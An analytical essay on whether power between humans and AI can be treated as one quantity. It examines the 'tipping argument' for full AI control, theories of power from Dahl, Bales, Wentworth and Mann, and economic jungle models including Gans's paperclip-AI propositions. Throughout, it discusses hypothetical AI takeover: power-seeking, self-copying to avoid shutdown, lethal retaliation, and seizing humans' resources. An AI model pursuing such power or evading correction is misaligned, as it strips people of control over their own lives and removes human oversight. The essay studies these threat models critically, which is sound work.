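# Whether power between humans and AI can be modeled as a single dimension

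## The argument that power flows to the more capable side

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), disagree about whether humans could share power for long with AI far more capable than themselves. Capability here means how well an agent can plan, reason and act, which is different from how much power it holds. A brilliant prisoner, for example, is very capable but has little power. Writers on the question usually have in mind two kinds of future system: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

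Many of these writers treat power as one quantity that passes from the less capable side to the more capable one. A scalar model of power gives each side's power as a single number. A multidimensional model lists several forms of power separately, such as ownership of factories and public trust, so a side can lead in one and trail in another. The choice of model affects what people expect of a partial arrangement, in which humans and AI each hold some power that the other cannot simply take. On the usual scalar picture, such an arrangement is a stage on the way to full control by one side.

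### The tipping argument

The reasoning behind that picture, here called the tipping argument, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Power is one quantity, so a single number can stand for what each side holds.
2. Humans and AI divide this quantity between them, and what one side gains the other loses.
3. Holding more power helps a side to gain more.
4. AI will become far more capable than humans, and greater capability brings greater power.
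5. Therefore every mixed division slides to one end, and with AI the more capable side, the end is full AI control.

This numbered form is a reconstruction. The authors who come closest to it assert some of the premises outright and leave others unspoken.

The 2026 essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence, gives one of the plainest statements of the conclusion. It says that when a smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, "the stronger party dictates the future while the weaker party effectively loses all agency". Its examples include Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru, who overthrew empires with very small forces. It uses them to argue that a newcomer with few resources can still win if it plans and coordinates better and captures the few positions on which the larger society depends.

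The cases support premise 4 less than they first appear to. By the essay's own account, Cortés had allies among peoples the Aztecs ruled, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war, among populations that disease had already weakened, so skill was only one of several causes. The catalogue also includes Napoleon, whom a coalition of his enemies eventually defeated. A collection of takeovers cannot show how often a stronger party failed, or settled for less than everything, because it leaves out those cases.

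*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, discusses why companies and governments are racing to build AGI. Aguirre writes that much of what underlies the race is the idea that "intelligence = power", with each competitor expecting to be the one who wields it. He thinks they have drawn the wrong lesson from this idea. AGI, he argues, would be "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", so the power would end up with the system and not its builder. He disagrees with the competitors about who would receive the power, but he does not dispute that intelligence brings power.

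AI could absorb power without seizing it. Aguirre describes competitors who hand over one decision after another, because a rival who uses AI advice decides faster and better, until humans only click to approve. The talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* similarly forecasts that once AI outperforms people at basically all jobs, there will be strong economic incentives to let it run companies, and that the same could happen in armies and governments.

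Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, retells an analogy from Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* for how this might feel from the inside. A human chief executive runs at one fiftieth of the speed of her own company, so several working weeks pass for her staff each night while she sleeps. They mean well but cannot wait for her, so they develop procedures that bypass her and make more and more of the decisions themselves. Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive". By the end, the executive still has her office and the legal authority to direct the company, but she has lost the practical ability to do so. This fits awkwardly with a scalar model, because a single number for her power would have to average the two.

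*Keep the Future Human* makes a starker comparison, likening a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors, even if the company's bylaws required obedience to the fern. Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from control theory. Roughly, a controller needs as many independent settings as the thing it controls has ways to vary. The law concerns how finely a slow, simple agent can steer a fast, complex one, and does not by itself imply that the complex agent will take whatever the simple one owns. For that, Aguirre relies on a parenthetical question about how long it would be before someone rewrote the bylaw.

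Other papers each supply a single premise. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues for a strong form of premise 4, that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, and adds that even the partial control possible in theory is unlikely to be fully achievable in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which examines how AGI might come to pursue goals its developers did not intend, addresses premise 2. It argues that such systems would gain power at humanity's expense, partly because "many types of power (such as military power) are zero-sum", and partly because humans would use whatever power they had to disable them. "Many types" is more cautious than premise 2, since it allows for types of power that are not zero-sum.

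People disagree about whether the first half of premise 4 is avoidable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, and wants to delay it until 2040. Aguirre thinks governments could prevent it by capping the computing power that goes into AI. This disagreement matters little for the tipping argument, because that argument is about what happens if the gap in capability opens.

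### Equilibrium, stability and the knife-edge

The conclusion of the tipping argument is a claim about stability. A system is in equilibrium when the forces on it balance, so that it stays where it is. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is in equilibrium, and so is a ball resting exactly on the top of a hill. After a small push, the ball in the bowl rolls back, so its equilibrium is stable, while the ball on the hill rolls away faster and faster. An equilibrium like the one on the hilltop, where any small disturbance grows, is called a knife-edge. Stability here covers only small disturbances, since a hard enough push would send the first ball over the rim of the bowl.

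On the scalar picture, all possible divisions of power lie along a line from full human control to full AI control. If premise 3 is right and the advantage it describes is strong enough, only the ends of the line are stable. The two sides may exactly hold each other in check at some point in between, but any slight gain from there makes the next gain easier. Some formal work builds in an assumption of this kind. For example, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives each AI a quantity of power and lets an AI that accumulates it appropriate the resources of weaker agents.

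Premises 1 to 3 do not settle which side ends up with the power. Humans currently hold nearly all of it, so if holding more power helps a side gain more, humans have the early advantage. For power to flow to AI, Premise 4 must therefore give capability so much weight that even a small AI share is past the tipping point and keeps growing. People who make this argument are drawn to examples like Cortés and Pizarro because they need to show that skill can beat a head start.

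Premise 3 also needs stronger wording than it usually gets. The division of power shifts toward the side with more only if that side's holding grows at a higher *percentage* rate. Suppose AI holds 60 units of power and humans hold 40, and both holdings grow by 10 per cent a year. In the first year AI gains 6 units and humans gain 4. Holding more has helped AI to gain more, as the premise requires, but the division stays at 60 to 40. If the human holding grows at 5 per cent instead, AI has about 94 per cent of the total after fifty years.

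Even then, the 94 per cent does not settle whether humans have lost power, because their own holding has grown more than elevenfold over those fifty years. They have lost badly if power is purely relative, as it is between two armies. But if power is the ability to feed, house and govern themselves, they may have more of it than they started with, so long as AI cannot take it from them.

### Three meanings of "one-dimensional"

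Part of the difficulty is that the statement "power is one-dimensional" can express three different claims.

- **Ranking.** It is always possible to tell which side has more power overall.
- **Fixed total.** The shares of the two sides add up to a constant, so one side's gain is the other's loss.
- **Single cause.** One thing, capability, determines how much power each side has.

People who accept one of these claims often end up accepting the other two, but each can be true while the others are false. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, share an island.

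Suppose first that machines are the only source of power there. Alder has four and Birch has six. A ship runs aground, and Alder salvages one more machine from its cargo while Birch salvages three, depending only on where the crates wash up. Birch is clearly ahead both before and after the wreck, but the total has risen from ten to fourteen for reasons unrelated to either company's capability.

Now suppose that power on the island comes from ten machines and ten seats on a council, and that nobody can add to either. A lottery has given Alder three machines and seven seats, and Birch seven machines and three seats. Every machine or seat that one company gains, the other loses. But unless there is some agreed rate at which seats count against machines, neither company is ahead overall, and again capability played no part. (The total here is fixed for each form of power separately. Had a single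 number stood for each company's power from the start, a ranking would have followed automatically.)

In the last version, each company builds as many machines as its capability allows, and wary voters give more seats to the less capable company. While the two are equally capable, each has five machines and five seats. Then Birch's capability doubles. Birch now has ten machines but only three seats, and Alder has five machines and seven seats. Capability accounts for all these numbers, yet the total number of machines has gone up, and neither company leads in both machines and seats.

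The tipping argument uses all three claims. Premise 1 includes the ranking but is stronger, because a number gives more information than an order. Premise 2 is the fixed total. The second half of premise 4 is the single cause, or at least the claim that capability outweighs every other cause. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For instance, if AI were reliably ahead of humans in power, that would not show that its lead was growing.

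In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith grants that intelligence has many dimensions but denies that this prevents comparison. He notes that what makes a house good to live in is multidimensional too, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. This is a sound defence of ranking where one side is better in nearly every respect, but a ranking by capability is not yet a ranking by power. Carlsmith himself gives a reason for caution about inferring power from capability. In response to the common argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, he points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

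### Carlsmith on sharing power

The same report contains a brief discussion of humans and AI sharing power, one of the few in this literature to address the possibility directly. Carlsmith assumes that humans will normally refuse to let an AI keep power it has gained against their intentions. He then considers cases where they cannot remove the system or will not accept the consequences of doing so. The AI might have made so many copies of itself that only shutting down the internet would get rid of them, or it might control weapons that would make continued conflict ruinous. A compromise may then be possible, or humans may be able to confine the AI to a limited domain, so that they share power without losing all of it.

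He is not hopeful about such a compromise. He writes that by then things have probably "become quite dire", and he doubts that it would be stable over the long term, because an AI with long-term goals that has already taken power in ways humans could not correct will still have incentives to take more, and its continued presence will give it opportunities.

This claim is narrower than the tipping argument because it applies only to systems that are hostile to human intentions and have already escaped correction. Carlsmith adds elsewhere that sharing power with AI may in the end be the right path for humanity, provided people choose it knowingly. His reason also does not establish his conclusion, because incentive and opportunity do not guarantee success. He calls getting from seeking power to having and keeping it "non-trivial". Earlier in the report, he lists separate means by which an AI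 might gain power, including hacking, money, computing hardware, automated factories, human labour and social influence, and he notes obstacles to several of them. A side that is strong in some of these and weak in others is hard to place on a single scale of power.

The same doubt applies to power that people give away freely. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a 2026 draft on how decision-makers might cede control, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and either can happen without the other. If that is right, even voluntary transfer involves at least two quantities.

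None of this refutes the tipping argument. A defender can reply that the forms of power are only temporarily separate, because a side with a large enough lead in one can convert it into the others. If machines can buy council seats cheaply, the island's two forms of power are in practice one. A scalar model also need not tip, since the balance could settle in the middle if each further gain became harder as a side's share grew. So the number of dimensions may matter less than whether a loss of human power sets off forces that restore it or deepen it, and how easily a lead in one form converts into a lead in the rest. It remains unclear whether any form of power that humans might keep would both recover from losses and be hard for a far more capable AI to obtain through its lead in other forms.

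## What "power" means and when one number can stand for it

Political theorists use "power" for two abilities that usually go together among humans but might not between humans and AI. Power-over is the ability to get another agent to do what it would not otherwise do. Power-to is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes, whether or not they affect anyone else. For example, a general has a great deal of power-over, while a hermit who can build a boat and cure his own fevers has only power-to.

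### Power over others and power to do things

The standard account of power-over comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957). Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic off its usual route does have power over the drivers. What matters is the difference the command makes, and Dahl measures it with two probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that someone does a certain thing if the other party acts to bring it about, and p₂ the chance if the other party does nothing. The amount of power is then

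M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a particular book over the holidays. Dahl threatens to fail him if he doesn't read it, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. Dahl's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.98.

This number covers one person and one kind of action. A fuller comparison would also count how many people respond and how wide a range of things they can be made to do, which Dahl calls the scope of power. He concluded that all three cannot be validly combined into a single scale. For example, he could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought it would be arbitrary to say which of them had more power, unless there was some reason to treat students and drivers as comparable. The strictest test he considers for scope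 avoids this problem because it counts one scope as greater than another only if it contains everything in the other and at least one thing more.

Comparing people's power can be difficult even inside one institution, because a single score can hide how their influence varies by issue. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for taxes and the economy. Only three senators were in the top third on both lists. Warren Magnuson tied for first place on foreign policy but was in the bottom third on taxes. Six others were in the top third on taxes and the bottom third on foreign policy.

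Dahl admits that the rankings need some caution. He and his colleagues had to infer influence from recorded votes, so a senator who guessed which way the majority would go, and voted with it, would have ranked highest without causing any of the results. The philosopher Brian Barry called this luck. *Power and luck* (2012) reports that he used the word for the probability of getting what you want without trying. If people in the future live well because powerful AI systems happen to want them to, they would be lucky on Barry's definitions, and they might have very little power.

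Dahl wrote only about power among people. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) extends the idea to machines. Roughly, Lazar thinks an AI system very likely has power over someone if it can affect that person substantially, could have done otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. He distinguishes the degree of power, its scope, and its concentration, which is how many people one party has power over. In an evenly divided electorate, a system that shifted each voter's chance of backing a candidate by a fraction of a per cent would have almost no power over any one voter, but it could decide the election.

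The philosopher Peter Morriss gave the most influential account of power-to, which he treats as close to plain ability. He distinguishes "ability", what someone could bring about if certain conditions held, from "ableness", what they can bring about as things stand. In Aguirre's analogy, a chief executive's company runs fifty times faster than she does. She could still overrule her staff if they waited for her, but they don't, so she has the ability without the ableness. Humans could be in the same position with an AI system that they are legally entitled to switch off but that their hospitals cannot do without.

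Morriss also warned against the "vehicle fallacy" of treating power as the same thing as the resources that produce it. Keith Dowding, another theorist of power, replies that this need not be a fallacy if one measures the resources correctly. Either way, a count of chips, dollars or soldiers measures power only if we know something about how their holder can use them.

In *Power to and power over* (2012), Pamela Pansardi argues that power-over and power-to are two aspects of a single concept, because power-to also depends on social relations. A person's power to buy a house, for instance, depends on a seller, a bank and a court that will enforce the contract. If she is right, an AI system that becomes able to do more in a world it shares with people will often change what those people can do too.

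### From AI power to human loss

The difference between the two kinds of power exposes a gap in a common argument about AI takeover. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, takes it as given that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and asks whether humans must therefore lose it. The simplest argument that they must runs as follows:

1. Power has a dual nature, so that whenever one party gains it, another loses.
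2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore others will lose power, and humans will very likely be among them.

Bales thinks the argument's conclusion does not follow, because the word "power" changes its meaning between the first line and the second. The first line is plausible for power-over, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but it is false for power-to. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and so be able to do more, and her patients, now healthy, can do more too. But the reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to. Money, computing hardware and technology are useful for reaching almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire them.

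Even power-over does not always leave someone worse off. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who tells the players what to do, with their consent and for their benefit. So strictly, the dual nature belongs to what he calls domination, which is illegitimate power over someone. He also avoids calling power "zero-sum", because that would require a common unit for adding up gains and losses. The second premise of the tipping argument, that what one side gains the other loses, assumes such a unit exists.

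Domination is one of three ways Bales thinks AI could disempower humans. Another is incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social ties. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humans lose influence over the large decisions that shape civilisation.

Each of these losses can occur without the others. An AI system might incapacitate people by stripping an area of the resources they need, without giving anyone an order. Bales also describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans could live well and govern themselves, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation did. A single number for human power in that future would be close to zero if it measured humans' share of the galaxy's resources,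 and high if it measured their capacity to live good lives.

Bales allows two better arguments for disempowerment, the first of which concerns power-over. AI systems might seek control over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building rivals. This requires capabilities in a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Weaker systems can't control people, and stronger ones have little reason to, because they can do the work better themselves and have nothing to fear from people.

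If capabilities rise gradually and this zone exists, AI should pass through it. The zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need or fear humans. Bales adds in a footnote that AI could be strong in the respects that let it seize power but weak in others, so that it still gained from human labour. Uneven capabilities of this kind would widen the zone. The argument is also easiest to make if force works better than trade. Force would be risky for an AI system if people could retaliate with AI of their own or ally with its competitors.

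The other argument needs no Goldilocks zone, because it does not require people to be either useful or dangerous. AI systems that acquire power-to may take land, energy and factories that people need, or change the physical world in ways that make it harder to live in. How much they would take depends on their goals. A system built to advise on one share trade within the next minute needs very little. A system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, always has a use for more. Bales calls goals of the second kind broadly scoped, and he regards it as an open question whether AI systems will have them. (Many systems with modest goals might also strip people of what they need between them, as a plague of locusts does.)

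Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers who did most to warn about superintelligence, do expect such goals. They imagine systems radically more capable than humans that pursue power without limit. Bales grants that if their assumptions hold, the case that humans would be disempowered is "relatively strong", but he thinks the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative, so he considers the matter unsettled.

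The tipping argument may still hold, but its defenders cannot derive human loss from the meaning of "power". They have to argue from claims about what AI systems will want, what they will be able to do, and which resources are scarce, and the answer may differ between resources.

### Dominance, bargaining power and getting what one wants

Bales's distinction leaves open how many numbers it would take to describe each kind of power. In *Three Notions of "Power"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, John Wentworth separates three notions of power and argues that two of them can each be reduced to one dimension, while the third cannot.

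Wentworth's example of dominance is Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, and he often sent them home with more valuable gifts. Wentworth takes this to suggest that the emperor's authority gave him little bargaining power, though it might equally show that he could afford to be generous. The example of bargaining power is Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, which Facebook bought for a billion dollars in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees. The sale presumably made Systrom very rich, but he commanded few people.

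The third notion of power is getting what one wants. The example is Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer who infected his wife and children with cowpox during a smallpox outbreak in 1774 because he believed this much milder disease would protect them. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, despite his authority and wealth.

Wentworth argues that dominance has one dimension because animals, including humans, sort themselves into a consistent order. If Bob backs down when Alice is aggressive, and Carol backs down from Bob, then Carol will also back down from Alice. This is a claim about observed behaviour, and a group that behaved differently would have no such ranking. The ranking also doesn't show how far Alice is above Bob.

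Bargaining power can be measured on one dimension for a different reason. When many people trade many goods, a little value can usually be passed from any trader to any other. Each good then has a price, and each trader has a budget, which Wentworth suggests thinking of in dollars. Prices let an owner add up the value of things as different as a farm, a patent and a year's labour.

But the sum depends on the prices. In the last version of the island example, Birch had ten machines and three council seats, while Alder had five machines and seven seats. If one seat trades for one machine, Birch's holdings are worth 13 machines and Alder's are worth 12. If one seat trades for two machines, Birch's are worth 16 and Alder's are worth 19. Alder's holdings are worth more than Birch's whenever the price of a seat is above 1.25 machines, even though neither company has gained or lost anything. And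 if nobody is allowed to sell a council seat, seats have no price, so the sum can't be calculated.

Jesty's kind of power is hard to treat this way because he could not have bought what he wanted. Few people knew how to protect anyone from smallpox, and a buyer could not have told them from the charlatans. Being able to prevent smallpox also does not help a person solve other problems of this kind, such as proving a theorem or reversing ageing, so Wentworth counts each of these abilities as a separate dimension of power.

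He then qualifies this by saying that some people may have a general skill at solving problems that nobody yet understands, and that this skill could be a single dimension. If one general skill determined success at every hard problem, the many dimensions of getting what one wants would come closer to being a single dimension, and a superintelligence would be ahead of humans on it.

### Would capable AIs dominate one another?

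Wentworth thinks dominance evolved as a simple way for animals to avoid damaging fights, and he expects more capable agents to make little use of it. He thinks people who picture an AI "taking over the world" tend to imagine a display of dominance, but that bargaining power and getting what it wants would matter more to such a system.

The commenter tailcalled thought Wentworth had this backwards. In tailcalled's view, dominance lies behind defence, law and taxes, so it will stay important however intelligent the agents are. But clever ideas like Jesty's will become plentiful, so a lack of them will hold people back less often.

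Wentworth answered by comparing markets with hierarchies. Prices give each participant the information and the incentive to do a useful part of the work. A hierarchy has no such mechanism, so as a company grows, everything soon has to wait for the attention of a few executives. An AI capable enough to keep track of everything would not need subordinates, because it could do all the work itself. A monopoly on violence also doesn't have to produce a hierarchy, since a government could enforce property rights and contracts and otherwise leave everyone alone.

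The reply was that rivals more interested in dominance would overthrow a government like that. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that autocracies fall behind market economies in industry and then in military strength. tailcalled expected roughly one AI to end up with a monopoly on violence. That AI might use all the resources in the solar system, or leave some for other agents and protect them from each other. He added that if human property rights survived well enough, humans would start out owning most resources, and the change would take time.

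Wentworth and tailcalled disagree partly because they use the same word differently. Wentworth means the instinct to rank and submit, while tailcalled means the ability to make credible threats. A threat can work on an agent without that instinct, so Wentworth's point about evolution does not show that threats will matter less among AIs. His point about markets is better, but it concerns how agents would organise production, and they might use markets for that even if one of them held all the weapons. Both argue from human states and companies, which may not show how AI systems would treat each other.

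Another commenter thought that Wentworth's list left out direct control over physical things. Suppose an AI were building factories on the sea floor and warned governments to leave it alone. The commenter wrote that if one of them attacked and the AI killed nearly everyone in response, this would be less like a struggle for rank than like a person spraying a wasp nest. Such an AI would not need to command or trade with anyone. It would have power-to on a very large scale, and people would suffer from how it used that power, as in the second of the two arguments Bales allows.

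### Five forms and four sources

Scholars of government and history have drawn up longer lists. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They describe five forms of power that any of the four can hold:

- Economic power allocates or withholds money, labour and other resources.
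- Epistemic power controls data and information systems, and so what counts as fact.
- Narrative power shapes how people interpret those facts.
- Authoritative power commands through recognised legitimacy, so it depends on consent.
- Physical power uses or threatens force, or controls movement and access to places.

They draw partly on the sociologist Michael Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), which traces human history through four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. The University of Sussex course notes *6 Sources of power* summarise ideological power as the social organisation of knowledge and meaning. Economic power organises how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the products of nature, and military power mobilises violence. Political power, for Mann, belongs to the state, which regulates a territory from the centre. The two lists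 match fairly well.

| Mann's source | Closest form in *The Digital Gorilla* | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Economic | Mann puts more weight on production |
| Ideological | Epistemic and narrative | One source becomes two forms |
| Military | Physical | Physical power also covers control of movement and infrastructure |
| Political | Authoritative | Mann's source belongs to the state, while companies can also hold authoritative power |

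The split in the second row affects how strong AI looks. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI's power is currently most obvious in the epistemic and narrative forms. Those are two of the five forms on their list, but they correspond to one of the four sources on Mann's. Counting the forms in which AI is strong therefore shows little by itself, because the count depends on how finely each list divides power.

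Mann's scheme also bears on whether one form of power underlies the others. The sociologist G. William Domhoff argues in *Four networks*, on his website Who Rules America, that none does, since any of the four can turn into any other. He compares power to energy, which has no primary form either. But a single number works very well for energy. Physicists measure heat, motion and electricity in joules because a given amount of one always corresponds to the same amount of another. So power could lack a primary form and still have a common measure if its forms exchanged at fixed rates, but nobody has found such rates for money, votes and soldiers.

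### When a ranking exists

A ranking is weaker than a common measure and needs only two conditions. Any two parties must be comparable, and the comparisons must not run in a circle. If both conditions hold for a group, each party can be given a number that matches its place in the order, but no set of numbers can represent comparisons that run in a circle.

A circle could arise if a third company, Cedar, came to the island and boats began to matter as well as machines and council seats.

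| | Machines | Seats | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Birch | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cedar | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When two companies quarrel, the one that leads in two of the three forms of power gets its way. Alder beats Birch because it has more machines and more boats. Birch beats Cedar because it has more machines and more seats. Cedar beats Alder because it has more seats and more boats. A single number for each company's power can't represent these results, because Alder's number would have to be higher than Birch's, Birch's higher than Cedar's, and Cedar's higher than Alder's.

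It would still be easy to calculate an index by adding up each company's holdings. Each total is six, so the index would rate the three companies as equal and wrongly predict a standoff in every quarrel.

The circle depends on the rule for settling quarrels, and the example does not show that power among humans, companies and AI systems is circular. Dahl's measure can never produce a circle, because it compares numbers for how much each actor changes the behaviour of the same or equivalent people, and numbers can always be ranked. But he allows the ranking only where those people and their responses are comparable, and he leaves that judgement to the researcher.

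A circle also needs at least three parties, so a model that divides the world into "humans" and "AI" excludes it and may make the balance of power look simpler than it is. The scheme of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues has four actors, so it allows a circle. For example, a state might be able to coerce a company, the company might be able to shut down an AI system, and the state might have come to depend on that system.

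### If AI leads in every form

Defenders of the tipping argument can reply that none of this matters if AI comes to lead in everything. Suppose there were only Alder and Birch again, and Birch had twelve machines and six of the ten council seats, while Alder had five machines and four seats. Birch would be ahead however much a seat counted. If one side has more of every form of power, then every index that treats more of each form as more power will put that side first, so nobody has to choose an index or agree on how much each form counts. Carlsmith's comparison of a mansion with a shack works for this reason. A lead in everything also removes the worry about circles, at least where AI is concerned, because a party that leads in everything ranks above all the others.

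AI may not lead in every form of power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say only that any of their four actors, including AI, "might dominate all five". Leading in every form gets harder as the list of forms becomes longer and finer. Their scheme includes votes and jury service among the things that people hold, and an AI system could not overtake people in these through capability alone. So far, its authority comes from the people and institutions that delegate decisions to it. A lead in economic, epistemic and physical power seems much easier to imagine than a lead in all five.

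Leading in every form of power establishes who is ahead, but not by how much. AI would lead in every form if it held 51 per cent of each, and also if it held 99.9 per cent. Most people would much prefer the first future.

A single number can predict whether the lead will grow only if it includes everything that affects what happens next. Suppose again that a council seat trades for one machine. Alder then scores 12 with either five machines and seven of the ten seats, or twelve machines and no seats. If the council can vote to confiscate machines, Alder can protect its machines in the first case, but in the second, Birch holds all ten seats and can take all of them.

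## Models in which power is a single number

Economists have built models in which the parties' power matters only through who is stronger, or by how much. With these models, one can check whether full control by one side follows from using a single measure of power or from some other assumption.

### The jungle economy

In an ordinary economic model, people own goods and trade them. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) replaces trade with force. Its model has a fixed stock of goods and agents ranked from strongest to weakest. Everyone knows the ranking, and it never changes. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has.

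The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent wants and is able to take something from a weaker agent. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an equilibrium exists by building one. The strongest agent takes the goods it likes best, the next strongest takes the best of what remains, and so on down the ranking. Suppose three people want three houses, one by a lake, one on a hill and one in a wood. Everyone likes the lake best and the wood least. The strongest person then lives by the lake, the next on the hill, and the weakest in the wood.

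The weakest person keeps a house because the others have no use for a second one. The general model also assumes that every agent can consume only a limited amount. Piccione and Rubinstein defend this assumption on the grounds that people's consumption is physically limited, but they accept that without it the strongest agent would get everything. So even where the strong can rob the weak at will, how much the weak keep depends on how much the strong want as well as on the ranking.

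The strongest agent is not necessarily the richest. If the strongest agent's favorite house is the one everyone else likes least, there are market prices at which that house is the cheapest.

In the jungle, the strong lose nothing by taking from the weak, which seems unrealistic because victims usually resist. Rubinstein defends this assumption in his closing comments by arguing that the weaker side may hand over its goods without a fight when both sides know who would win. He adds that many societies have rituals that show who is stronger. This defence depends on the ranking being common knowledge. Humans and a new kind of AI system would have no past conflicts to judge by, so either might overestimate its chances and fight.

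The basic model also rules out coalitions. Allowing them would require more information than a ranking contains. If Ann is stronger than Bob and Bob is stronger than Cass, Bob and Cass together might or might not be able to beat Ann. This matters for AI because a system stronger than any one person or government might still be weaker than all of them acting together.

### A superintelligence in the jungle

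The economist Joshua Gans, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adds a single AI to the jungle. Each human has a strength *s* between 0 and 1 and starts with *f*(*s*) units of a general resource. The AI starts with no resources, and its only goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom invented the paperclip example to show that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal and no desire to dominate anyone could still have a use for the whole Earth.

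Under Gans's Proposition 1, the AI takes everything in the only equilibrium if it is stronger than the strongest human and would still benefit from one more unit of the resource when it already holds nearly all of it. Gans omits the proof as trivial, which it is, because an agent that wants everything and can take it without giving anything up will do so.

The second condition removes the limit on consumption that protected the weak in the original jungle. If the AI could use only 60 per cent of the world's resources, humans would keep the other 40 per cent, however much stronger the AI was. Gans accepts that most materials are useless for making paperclips with present technology, but he argues that the AI could research ways to use more of them. It would keep investing until the last unit spent on research made only one more unit usable.

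He also recounts Bostrom's argument that a modest goal might not help. An AI told to make a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had counted them correctly, so it might keep using resources to make more or check its count. Whether real systems would behave like this is part of the open question Bales raised about broadly scoped goals.

The AI also has to be able to take from many people at once. In the original jungle, an agent can take from only one weaker agent at a time. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) shows that, under slightly weaker assumptions about what agents want and can consume, this restriction allows equilibria other than the one in which agents choose in order of strength. Gans relies on the paper's extension, in which an agent can take from several weaker agents at once.

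So far, the AI has simply been given its strength. In Proposition 2 it starts with none and has to buy it. Reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*) units of the resource, and allows the AI to take everything held by people weaker than *y*. It therefore chooses *y* to make the following as large as possible:

∫₀^y *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

The integral is what the AI takes, and *c*(*y*) is what it spends on becoming strong enough to take it. If each small increase in strength brings in more than it costs, so that *f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) at every level, the AI raises its strength to *y* = 1 and takes everything. Gans shows that it also does so if the cost of each further increase rises at least as fast as people's holdings do and robbing the strongest person is still worthwhile.

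For example, suppose everyone holds the same amount of resources, with a total of 1. If reaching strength *y* uses 0.4*y*² of resources, the last increase uses 0.8 per unit of strength and brings in 1, so the AI takes everything and has 0.6 left for paperclips. If it uses *y*² instead, increases beyond *y* = 0.5 use more than they bring in. The AI then robs the weaker half of humanity and leaves the stronger half alone, even though power is one-dimensional and the AI always wants more.

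This outcome requires the stronger half to leave the AI alone too. Under the rule of the jungle, they could take back everything it had gathered, but Gans's formula omits that loss. If they did, any strength short of the maximum would be worthless to the AI, and its best option would be either to become the strongest agent or not to start.

The AI must also use resources it has already taken for each increase in strength. Gans points out that the first increase must therefore require no resources, and that philosophers usually suppose the AI starts by persuading people or trading with them. If gaining even a little power over others required many resources, an AI that began with none could be stuck, even though taking everything would have gained it more resources than it used.

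### Why an AI might decline to build a stronger one

Proposition 3 reaches a more surprising conclusion, that a superintelligent paperclip maker might choose to stay weak. It rests on two assumptions:

- **A1.** An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs that have specialised goals.
- **A2.** To become more powerful, an AI needs a specialist in accumulating power.

By Gans's definition, the creator of an AI has a control problem if the AI has different interests, is stronger than the creator, and wants more resources than it could get by robbing only the creator and others no stronger than the creator. Under these conditions, the creator loses everything.

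The paperclip AI would face the same problem if it built a power specialist. The specialist would grow stronger than its maker and use all the resources it could get, including its maker's, to gain more power. The paperclip AI could then make no paperclips, but it can make some if it doesn't build the specialist, so it doesn't build it. It is willing to build a research specialist, because that system cannot take anything, and the research specialist declines to build a power specialist for the same reason the paperclip AI does. The AIs must get all their resources through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that the paperclip AI cannot make humans worse off.

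If this is right, a huge gap in capability can open without the AI gaining any power. Humans do not have to defend themselves, because the danger from the AI's own successor deters it.

But most of the argument depends on A1. Gans acknowledges that an AI might be able to rewrite itself while remaining committed to its original goal. It could then gain power without employing anyone, and Proposition 2 would apply again. He says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible.

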